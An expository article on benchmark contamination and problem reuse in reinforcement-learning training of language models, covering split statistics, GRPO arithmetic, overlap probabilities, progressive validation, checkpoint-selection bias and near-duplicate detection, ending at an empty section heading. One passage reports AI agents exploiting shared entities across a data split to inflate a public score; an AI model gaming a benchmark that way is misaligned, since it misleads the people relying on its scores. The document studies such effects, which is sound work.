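# Benchmark contamination and problem reuse in reinforcement-learning curricula

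## Problem pools, training splits and what a test score measures

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data contains problems from the test used to score the model, or equivalent problems. It can happen at any stage of building a language model, but it takes a particular form in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The problems come from a finite set called the problem pool, and a curriculum is the choice and order of problems from it. Developers fill their pools from competition archives and older public datasets. Many tests draw on the same sources, so a test problem can easily end up in the pool. Because the pool is finite, a long training run uses the same problems more than once.

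### What a test score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers. Its makers usually divide it into a training split, which anyone may train on, and a test split reserved for scoring. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, one of two mathematics benchmarks that appear often in work on contamination. It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, who get six each. The released files hold 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*.

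The other benchmark, MATH, is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Every solution ends in a boxed final answer, which a program can compare with a model's answer, using a few rules to treat different notations, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. This automatic checking later made such problems attractive for reinforcement learning.

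A model's score is the share of test problems it answers correctly. The score matters as an estimate of p, the true rate at which the model would solve unseen problems of the same kind. If the test's n problems are drawn at random from that kind, the score equals p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a model with a true rate of 80% on grade-school word problems, the standard error on GSM8K's 1,319-problem test split is about 1.1 percentage points. For a model with a true rate of 50%, it is about nine points on a 30-problem test such as two papers of the AIME, an American invitational mathematics contest.

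All of this assumes that the test problems did not influence the model. Suppose a model solves 60% of fresh problems and 95% of problems it has trained on, and a fifth of the test has leaked into training. Its expected score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95, or 67%. A larger test with the same share of leaked problems would reduce the random error but would still overstate the model's performance on fresh problems by seven points on average.

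Training problems can inflate a test score without being exact copies of test problems. Cobbe and colleagues told their problem writers not to reuse settings or templates, and computed similarity scores between problems to catch those who did. They reasoned that a score on held-out problems means more when each problem is nearly unique. If the test asks about Beth's cookies and the training split asks about Tom's muffins with different numbers, a correct answer may show only that the model has learned the template. A training problem with the same template as a test problem but a different answer is a changed instance. A semantic duplicate is even closer to the test problem because it has the same content in different words. How much either should count as cheating depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure. Changed instances are acceptable if the score is meant to show whether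 a model can solve problems of this type, but not if it is meant to show whether the model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

### One training step, with numbers

The usual method for training on such problems is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the model's final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for updating the model from these rewards. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem.

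The reference answer to the cookie problem is 6. The training program draws the problem from the pool and has the model generate a group of answers, called rollouts. Eight is a realistic number. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used eight, while *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The rollouts differ because the model samples its words at random. If three of the eight end in 6 and five end in something else, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

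GRPO next computes an advantage for each rollout, a number for how much better or worse it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives +1.21 and −0.72, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

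The algorithm then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it, a token being roughly a word or piece of a word. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the three correct rollouts more probable and those of the five wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how strongly one batch can push the probabilities, commonly to within 20% of their old values, and the original version of GRPO adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. A real training step does this for many problems at once. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each.

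The advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group are correct:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This happens often. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all eight rollouts get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. This probability is under 1% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99.

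*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by oversampling. It discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. The model can therefore attempt a problem without learning from it, which complicates any count of how often the run has "used" that problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size discards hard problems for which a larger group could have produced a correct answer. At a success rate of 2%, the chance that every rollout fails is 85% with eight rollouts and 27% with 64.

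A contaminated problem whose answer the model already knows by heart barely changes the model in RLVR, because the rollouts are all correct and get the same reward. The model changes most on problems it occasionally answers correctly.

### What a leaked problem can teach

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each next token of a huge body of text. If that text includes a test problem with its worked solution, training pushes the model towards reproducing the wording of both. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes later, pushes the model towards reproducing written answers to the questions it is shown. *DeepSeekMath* explains that fine-tuning gives equal weight to each output in a dataset, whereas GRPO takes outputs from the current model and weights them by how well they did.

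A problem pool for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only questions and their final answers. Each question is used as a prompt, and the model isn't trained to reproduce it. The reference answer goes to the checking program, never to the model. The training signal is only whether each of the model's own attempts matched that answer, which is at most one bit of information per rollout.

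If the model never produces the right answer to a leaked test problem, all the rewards are zero and the leak teaches it nothing about that answer. This makes the leak weaker than a leaked written solution, from which the model can learn to copy steps it could never have found.

*DeepSeek-R1* based its accuracy reward on the final answer alone and placed no constraint on the reasoning. A rollout that derives the answer 6 and one that guesses it therefore earn the same reward, and the update strengthens both. Over repeated training on the problem, a model could learn to associate the question with its answer even if the data never included a solution. This process can also reinforce an earlier leak. If a model remembers a test answer from pre-training just well enough to give it in one rollout out of eight, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight.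 Experiments are needed to determine whether models actually learn answers this way rather than learning better methods.

### How test problems get in

The main route for contamination is the web text used in pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many MATH problems are available from a public competition website, so copies were online before the benchmark existed. Wu and colleagues point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions. A developer who starts from someone else's pre-trained model inherits any contamination and often cannot inspect the training text.

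Fine-tuning data is smaller and easier to check than pretraining data, and checks have found test problems in it. *Tulu 3* compared public fine-tuning sets with its tests and removed 11.3% of one mathematics set, NuminaMath-TIR, because it matched problems in MATH. Many such sets are compiled from other sets, so a test problem can be copied several times before anyone trains on it.

The third route is the RLVR pool itself. *DAPO* built its pool of 17,000 problems from the web and official competition homepages, then evaluated the trained model on AIME 2024, which is also a competition. Similar sourcing does not prove overlap, but it makes a check necessary. Respecting a benchmark's official split does not guarantee that its training and test problems differ. *Concise-9B* (2026), which describes a reasoning model trained to think more briefly, had already filtered its competition problems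 against the training data. A final comparison of all held-out problems with those used in training still flagged 3 in its hard set, 35 in its confirmation set and 427 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Most were MATH test problems that nearly duplicate training problems, or MMLU-Pro questions derived from the test questions of an older exam, MMLU. The developers excluded all the flagged problems.

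The last route needs no test problem in the training data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, distinguish leaks through the data from leaks through the evaluator, where someone queries the same held-out test repeatedly and keeps whatever scores best. If twenty independent models, each with a true success rate of 50%, are scored on the same 30 problems, the best of them will score around 67% on average, by luck. Successive versions of one model are more alike than independent models, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it still pushes the best score upward. *DAPO* reports AIME 2024 scores rising from 30 to 50 as it adds its techniques one after another, and the last figure is also its headline result. AIME 2024 was therefore not an untouched test by the end, although this does not show that the headline result is inflated. The *Tulu 3* developers guarded against this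 problem by keeping a second group of benchmarks whose scores they did not examine during development.

### Two meanings of "without replacement"

A sample is drawn without replacement when items, once taken, are not returned to the pool. In this subject, the phrase applies to two separate operations that are easy to confuse.

When problems are divided between training and testing, "without replacement" means that a problem put in training cannot also be put in the test. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for example, OpenAI researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into training and scored their models only on the remaining 500, chosen at random. But the rule applies to entries in a list, so if the list contains the same problem twice in different words, the rule still allows one copy in training and the other in the test.

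The other operation is drawing problems during a training run. Here "without replacement" means that a drawn problem does not return until the run has used all the others. One full pass through the pool is an epoch. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which its developers report as 1.6 epochs. If the sampler drew without replacement, every problem came up once and about 60% came up a second time. The eight or sixteen rollouts within a step belong to a single draw, so they do not count as repeats.

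Tan, Geng and colleagues define the reuse factor as the number of passes over a small pool of problems in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). With a budget of 10,000 draws, a reuse factor of 25 means 400 distinct problems, each drawn 25 times. Wang and colleagues used the smallest possible pool, a single problem copied until it filled the batch.

A training run can avoid repeating problems within an epoch and still train on test problems, and the reverse is also possible. If 50 test problems have slipped into a pool of 10,000, a sampler that never repeats a problem within an epoch will show the model all 50 once per epoch. A sampler that draws with replacement from a clean pool will show the model some problems several times and others not at all, but none will be from the test.

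## Drawing from a finite pool: the arithmetic of overlap and repetition

### Overlap between two independent draws

Suppose a developer picks n training problems at random from an archive of N problems, and the makers of a test separately pick m problems at random from the same archive. Each test problem has a chance of n/N of being among the developer's picks. Adding this chance over all m test problems gives the average overlap:

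expected number of shared problems = nm/N

The count follows the hypergeometric distribution, as does the number of aces in a hand of cards. With N = 12,500, n = 7,500 and m = 500 (sizes borrowed from MATH), the average overlap is 300 problems, with a standard deviation of about 11. On average, 60 percent of the test would be in the training data. Two teams that sample the same competition archive without consulting each other create this kind of overlap by accident.

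Much smaller draws still overlap often. A training set of 1,000 problems and a test of 30, both drawn at random from an archive of 50,000, share only 0.6 problems on average. The chance that all 30 test problems miss the training set is about 0.98³⁰, or 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one shared problem. With a 500-problem test, the average overlap is ten problems, and the chance of no overlap is less than one in 20,000.

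The chance of no overlap is approximately e^(−nm/N), so two samples of about √N problems each will probably share at least one. For the archive of 50,000, that is about 224 problems per sample.

These figures assume that both teams pick uniformly, but real teams don't. They are likely to favour well-known competitions, which raises the overlap. If half of each team's picks come from the same popular tenth of the archive, the average overlap in the 30-problem example rises from 0.6 to about 1.7, and the chance of at least one shared problem rises from 45% to 83%.

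The training and test sets cannot overlap if they come from a single draw without replacement. To do this, one can shuffle the archive once, then assign the first n problems to training and the next m to the test.

### Twins on both sides of a split

Splitting a list of problems without replacement keeps any row from landing in both training and test, but two different rows can still contain much the same problem. Two problems are twins if one is a semantic duplicate or a changed instance of the other. Suppose a share d of the test problems have a twin elsewhere in the pool, and a fraction f of the pool goes to training. A random split puts each of those twins in training with a probability of about f, so a share of about d × f of the test problems leak, meaning they have a twin in training. If 10% of test problems have a twin and 60% of the pool goes to training, about 6% of the test problems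 leak, or 30 out of 500. Finding the value of d requires searching real pools.

A larger training split makes this worse. OpenAI's split of MATH put 12,000 problems in training and 500 in testing, so f was 0.96 and almost any twin of a test problem would have landed in training. Test problems with several twins are also more likely to have one in training. With f = 0.6, the chance that at least one twin lands there is 60% for a problem with one twin, 84% for two and 94% for three.

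The remedy is to group twin problems before splitting and keep each group on one side, but this is easy to get wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, worked with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 GSM8K questions into 250 templates at three difficulty levels and fills each template with new numbers. Qiu first split the templates at random within each level. No template fell on both sides, but nearly all of the roughly 35 original questions behind the smaller part also had a template from another level in the larger part. Splitting by original question removed this overlap. Qiu's main result, a prediction about the noise in scores, hardly changed.

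In one of Prasad and colleagues' synthetic datasets, a shared source matters a great deal. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is a learnable function of the row's features plus an offset specific to the entity. An 80–20 split by row leaves the same entities on both sides, so a program can average an entity's training targets and recover its offset without learning anything general. This doesn't help on a hidden set with new entities. Language-model judges found that seven AI agents, told to maximise the public score, exploited the shared entities in 82.5% of runs. Twins inflate mathematics scores by the same mechanism, but the example can't show by how much, because Prasad and colleagues chose the size of the offset themselves.

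Grouping has two costs. Someone has to find the twins first, and a missed twin can still leak. Also, if whole groups go to the test, the test will contain problems that resemble each other, and ten variants of one template carry less information than ten unrelated problems. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of the average:

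design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ

V is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same group. If ρ is 0, grouping makes no difference. If ρ is 1, a group of ten variants counts as one problem.

Qiu measured this with a small mathematics model. When 100 test problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 and predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The measured ratio was about 3.5. The formula underestimated the ratio because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each draw of 100 templates used much of a small stock, so the scores varied less than the formula predicts. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the ten-by-ten problems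 as unrelated were far too narrow, containing the right score only 51% of the time.

An evaluator can keep only one problem from each group, or widen the error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

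### From leaked problems to inflated scores

Let c be the share of test problems that leaked, a the model's accuracy on the clean ones and b its accuracy on the leaked ones. Then:

observed score = (1 − c)a + cb = a + c(b − a)

The inflation is c(b − a). With the earlier example's accuracies of 60% and 95%, a 10% leak gives an observed score of 63.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. The standard error on a 500-problem test is about 2.2 points, so this much inflation is hard to distinguish from luck.

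The formula can also run backwards. An evaluator who knows c but not b can use the fact that b is at most 100%:

a ≥ (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

With an observed score of 63.5% and 10% of the test leaked, the clean accuracy is at least 59.4%. If leaks never hurt, it is also at most 63.5%. So a reader who knows how much of the test leaked can limit the damage to about four points without knowing anything about how the model learned. (This ignores sampling error, and it fails if the search missed some of the leaked problems.)

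An evaluator who knows exactly which problems leaked can detect the effect more easily by comparing scores on the leaked and clean problems. In the example, the model scores 35 points higher on the 50 leaked problems than on the 450 clean ones, with a standard error of about four points on the difference. That gap is unmistakable, whereas the 3.5-point inflation of the overall score was not. But some of the gap could exist without any leak, because problems that circulate widely are more likely to leak and may also be easier or belong to types that the model has practised more. For the same reason, dropping the leaked problems may leave a test that is harder than the original.

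Leaks can change models' rankings as well as their scores, and a leak in one developer's pool harms a leaderboard more than a leak that every model shares. Suppose two models solve 60% and 70% of clean problems, and both solve 95% of the same leaked problems, which make up 10% of the test. Their scores are 63.5% and 72.5%, so the order stays the same and the gap shrinks from ten points to nine. If only the weaker model has trained on leaked problems, and they make up 30% of the test, it scores 70.5% and overtakes the stronger model, which scores 70%.

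The accuracy b depends on the kind of leak, and only experiments can measure it.

### Coverage and repeats within a run

How often the model sees each problem in training depends on whether problems are drawn from the pool with or without replacement. Suppose a run makes N draws with replacement from a pool of N problems. The chance that a given problem is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for any large pool. The run therefore covers about 63% of the pool, with about 37% of problems drawn exactly once and 26% drawn twice or more. A shuffled pass of the same length draws without replacement, so it uses every problem once.

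| Draws, as a multiple of pool size | With replacement: never drawn | Drawn once | Drawn twice or more | Shuffled passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | half drawn once, half never |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | all drawn once |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | all drawn twice |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | all drawn three times |

When problems are drawn with replacement from a pool of 10,000, it takes about 98,000 draws on average to see every problem at least once, nearly ten times the size of the pool.

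This changes which leaked problems the model sees. In the earlier example of 50 leaked problems in a pool of this size, 10,000 draws with replacement show the model about 32 of them, and about 13 of those more than once, while a shuffled epoch shows it all 50. Either way, leaked problems account for 50 draws on average. Whether 50 problems seen once do more damage than 32 seen unevenly depends on how quickly the model learns from repetition, which experiments on small pools address.

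Some programs prevent repeats only within a single batch, which does little to ensure that every item gets used. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) compared sampling methods for game-playing agents that learn from a stored buffer of past moves. In a simulation with a small buffer, drawing without replacement within each batch still left some items unused, while others came up more than ten times. A shuffled pass through the whole buffer kept every item to six uses or fewer.

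Shuffling may also speed up learning, which is separate from contamination. For smooth, strongly convex functions (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the error in theory shrinks as 1/K² over K shuffled epochs, compared with 1/K for draws with replacement, provided K is large enough. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, but Fujita found modest gains in practice. Shuffling gave higher average scores in eight of ten Atari games with one learning algorithm and nine of ten with another, though many of the differences were within noise.

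### Why the first visit is a fair test

A training run logs the reward on every problem it draws. The first time it draws a problem, the model has not yet been updated on that problem. If the order is random, the problem is also a random draw from those the run has not used. The average first-visit reward is therefore a running estimate of how well the current model does on new problems from the pool. This estimate requires no extra rollouts because it uses the ones generated for training.

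Statisticians call this progressive validation. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) defined it for ordinary supervised learning. The method tests the model on each example before adding that example to the training data, then averages the results. The paper proved that this estimate has the same error bound as a separate hold-out set of the same size. After m examples, the chance that it overstates the true average by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m), and the same bound applies to understating it. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about six points of the true average for 500 first visits and about 1.4 points for 10,000.

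Each new example is independent of the model tested on it, so whatever happened earlier, the gap between the reward and the model's true success rate is zero on average. These gaps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up as they would for a hold-out set, even though each model depends on all the earlier examples, which makes successive results dependent. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses a closely related method called rolling validation, and points out that updating the estimate requires only the latest model and the next example.

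Blum and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average over the whole sequence of models, not to the last model alone. If a model improves steadily from 40% to 60% during an epoch, its first-visit average over that epoch is about 50%. A moving average over the last few hundred problems is closer to the current model's ability, but noisier.

When the model sees a problem for the second time, its reward may reflect learning specific to that problem as well as general improvement. Suppose its average reward rises to 75% in the second epoch. A developer can't tell from the log how much each contributed to the rise, but could find out by holding back a random slice of the pool and introducing it during the second epoch. If the model averages 68% on the new problems and 75% on the old ones over the same period, the seven-point difference is the effect of having already trained on the old ones.

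First visits can also mislead:

- If the pool contains twins, the model may already have trained on a problem's twin when it first draws the problem. With 10% of problems in twin pairs, 5% of first visits in a shuffled epoch are really second visits in this sense.
- If the model saw the pool during pre-training, first-visit reward includes whatever it remembers. It is then a fair estimate for this pool and an inflated one for problems written yesterday.
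- If the program logs rewards only after discarding groups of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, as *DAPO*'s method does before each update, the average is wrong from the start. Take a pool in which the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its true average is 62.5%. With eight rollouts per problem, the groups that survive the filter average about 46%, because most of the groups for easy problems are all correct and disappear.

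### Curricula that break the estimate

This arithmetic assumes that problems come in random order, but many curricula go from easy to hard or favour problems that the model solves about half the time.

When problems are sorted by difficulty, logged reward reflects both the model's progress and the changing difficulty of the problems. Suppose half the pool is easy and half hard, and over one epoch the model improves steadily from 80% to 90% on easy problems and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. Its true average rises from 50% to 60%, but neither order produces that curve. If the easy problems come first, logged reward rises from 80% to 85%, drops to 25% at the halfway point, and then rises to 30%. If the hard ones come first, logged reward jumps from 25% to 85% at the halfway point.

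Choosing problems by past success causes a different distortion. A sampler that targets problems the model solves about half the time keeps the average reward near 50% no matter how good the model becomes. The reward curve then mostly reflects how well the sampler hits that target.

Weighting can often correct the estimate when the sampler draws at random but unevenly. Each reward is multiplied by (1/N)/q before averaging, where q is the probability that the sampler picks that problem and 1/N is the probability under uniform sampling. Suppose the model solves 80% of the easy half of the pool and 20% of the hard half, and the sampler spends 80% of its draws on the hard half. The raw average is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20, or 32%. Easy problems make up 50% of the pool but only 20% of the draws, so their weight is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Hard problems get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted average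 is 0.2 × 2.5 × 80 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 20, or 50%, which matches the model's solve rate on the whole pool.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few rewards with large weights dominate the average. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted draws in this example give about the same precision as 640 uniform ones. The correction also requires the program to record the actual probability of each draw. When a run draws without replacement, these probabilities change as it uses up the hard problems, and the remaining problems become easier on average than the full pool.

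Reweighting cannot correct for problems that the sampler never picks. Qiu encountered this limitation with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. In one design, each test consisted of 40 tasks from a single repository, and only three repositories had that many. The tasks in the other nine could never be selected, so no reweighting could give an unbiased score for the full 500. A curriculum that permanently drops "too hard" problems has the same defect. So does a strict sort, because every problem except the next in order has zero probability of selection. In those cases, a developer can report progress separately for each difficulty level, or reserve a small random stream of problems for measurement without changing the curriculum.

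### Extra rollouts and extra problems

A run with eight rollouts per problem produces eight rewards for every draw, and it is tempting to count them all as data. Miller's analysis shows why they aren't worth as much as eight separate problems. The variance of an average score over n problems with K answers each is:

variance = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / K) / n

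More rollouts reduce only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise separates prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions. Asking the same questions again cannot reduce data noise.

In Miller's worked example, problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between problems is then 1/12, and the average variance within a problem is 1/6. Even an infinite number of rollouts per problem would remove only two-thirds of the total variance. With 4,000 rollouts in total, 500 problems with eight rollouts each give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while 4,000 problems with one rollout each give 0.8.

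This explains some of the jitter in training curves. A step with 32 questions and 16 rollouts each, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, yields 512 rewards. If the rewards were independent, the standard error of the batch average would be about 2.2 points. Under the uniform-difficulty assumption it is 5.4 points, so the logged reward could easily jump by five points from one step to the next even if the model hadn't changed.

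### Choosing checkpoints on the same test

The last leak route described earlier, repeated scoring on one test, is part of ordinary development. Developers save a model at many points during training, score each checkpoint on a test, and keep the best. They then adjust the settings and try again.

The best score among 20 equally good, independent models exceeds their true success rate by an average of about 1.9 standard errors through luck alone. For 20 checkpoints from one run, each with a true success rate of 50% and errors that have a correlation of 0.8, the average excess is about 1.9 percentage points on a 500-problem test and 7.6 percentage points on a 30-problem test.

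Adaptive choices, where each attempt builds on earlier feedback, can do far more damage. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on fresh data.

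Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a contestant could exploit a leaderboard without looking at the questions. The contestant submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each question. The upward bias in the final score grows as √(k/n) for a test of n questions. With 400 submissions and 500 questions, a normal approximation puts that score at about 69%, even though the submitted answers were all random. Choosing the best of k models fixed in advance produces an error that grows only with √(log k).

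Blum and Hardt's proposed defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Contestants therefore learn little from small fluctuations, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root of that number. Dwork and colleagues' alternative checks each result against the held-out data but reveals almost nothing unless the training and held-out results disagree.

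Benchmarks without these defences have held up better than the theory would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost a decade. They followed the original construction procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same ranking. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Later models therefore lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

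Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the bias by training 36,000 models. They tried 30 settings in each run and compared choosing the best one on a validation set with choosing it on the test set. Tuning on the test set added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller language dataset. Rankings hardly changed. However, they drew the settings at random, so the experiment didn't measure the bias that arises when earlier scores guide later choices.

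Researchers have offered several explanations for the mild results. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only ask whether they have beaten the record are already using something like the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity of competing models' predictions, which makes many submissions equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, argue that successful training strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit quirks of the test.

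Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents that searched for good models on eight datasets. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description of the winning strategy could largely match the original agent's performance. Telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best, one bit per attempt, worked as well as giving it full scores. With this one-bit feedback, 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 attempts, the reported score is guaranteed to be within 2.4 points of the truth at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. But the error bound scales with 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so on a 500-problem test the 4.7 points become about 15, which is too loose to be useful.

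Language-model developers also track many benchmarks, which weakens the argument from record-chasing. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the worst-case test size needed for reliable reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. A submission that doesn't set an overall record can still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, and so reveal something about the test. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, they submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules that the feedback favoured. With feedback only on new overall records, the result came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. With task-by-task feedback on every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the share rose to 95%. Allouah and Duchi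 leave open how often ordinary development causes such overfitting.

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from tests with thousands of examples, so it is a poor guide to a 30-problem mathematics contest that a team runs every few hundred training steps. A developer can avoid the bias by reserving part of the pool for choosing checkpoints, removing duplicates and near-duplicates of the test problems from that part, and running the test once at the end.

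## Searching training pools for test problems

Measuring how much of a test has leaked into a training pool requires comparing the problems in each and deciding which pairs match. The comparison mostly takes computing power, but deciding what matches is harder. A rule loose enough to catch reworded test problems also catches many ordinary training problems, and researchers who have run such searches disagree about what counts as a match.

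### One test problem and four lookalikes

Take the cookie problem in this wording: "Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get?" Suppose a pool contains four items that resemble it:

- **A reformatted copy** has the same words with different capitals, spacing and mathematical markup.
- **A light edit** has "friends" instead of "people" and "friend" instead of "person".
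- **A reworded copy** reads: "Sixteen friends split the cookies that Beth made, four trays with 24 on each. What is each friend's share?"
- **A changed instance** has 12 people instead of 16, so the answer is eight instead of six.

The first three are the test problem. The fourth is a different problem, although a developer may still want to remove it.

The usual methods range from literal ones that need little compute to more flexible ones that need more, as in the pipeline that Xin tested in *What Should We Remove?* (2026). Exact matching needs the least. A program converts both texts to lower case, standardizes the spacing and markup, and checks whether the results are identical. This catches the reformatted copy but misses the other three.

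Matching on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tolerates some editing. The program counts how many of the test problem's runs also occur in the training item. The test problem has 22 words, so it contains 15 eight-word runs and ten thirteen-word runs. Each edited word breaks every run it belongs to, so the lightly edited copy keeps seven of the eight-word runs but only two of the thirteen-word runs. The reworded copy shares no two consecutive words with the original.

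MinHash is a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct runs in both texts divided by the number in either. With three-word runs, the light edit shares 15 of 25 runs (0.60) and the changed instance shares 17 of 23 (0.74). To avoid comparing full lists of runs, the program turns each run into a fixed but random-looking number with a hash function and keeps only the lowest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Xin's pipeline estimates the similarity from 128 such functions, with a standard error of about 0.04 when the true similarity is 0.74.

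| Training item | Exact match | Eight-word runs kept | Thirteen-word runs kept | Jaccard similarity | Same problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted copy | yes | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | yes |
| Light edit | no | 47% | 20% | 0.60 | yes |
| Reworded copy | no | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | yes |
| Changed instance | no | 47% | 10% | 0.74 | no |

A filter with a Jaccard cut-off of 0.7 would delete the changed instance and keep both the light edit and the reworded copy, which is the opposite of what someone who only wants to remove the test problem itself would want.

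Embedding similarity looks past the wording. A neural network converts each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A reworded copy of a test problem should score high even if it shares no phrases with the original. Unfortunately, a version with one number changed should also score high, because one number contributes little to the meaning of the text. Each embedding model also has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.80 can be strict for one and loose for another.

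A language model can act as a judge by reading both problems and choosing a label. In Xin's pipeline the labels are "same", "subsumes", "variant" and "different", where "subsumes" means that one problem contains the other. A judge can detect that 16 has become 12 and that the answer has changed, but running it on every pair would take far too much compute. Xin's audit involved about 3.3 billion possible pairs of training item and test problem. Methods that need less compute reduced these to 21,796 candidates, about one pair in 150,000, so the judge could not catch any match that those methods missed.

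### Eight removal rules on sixteen pools

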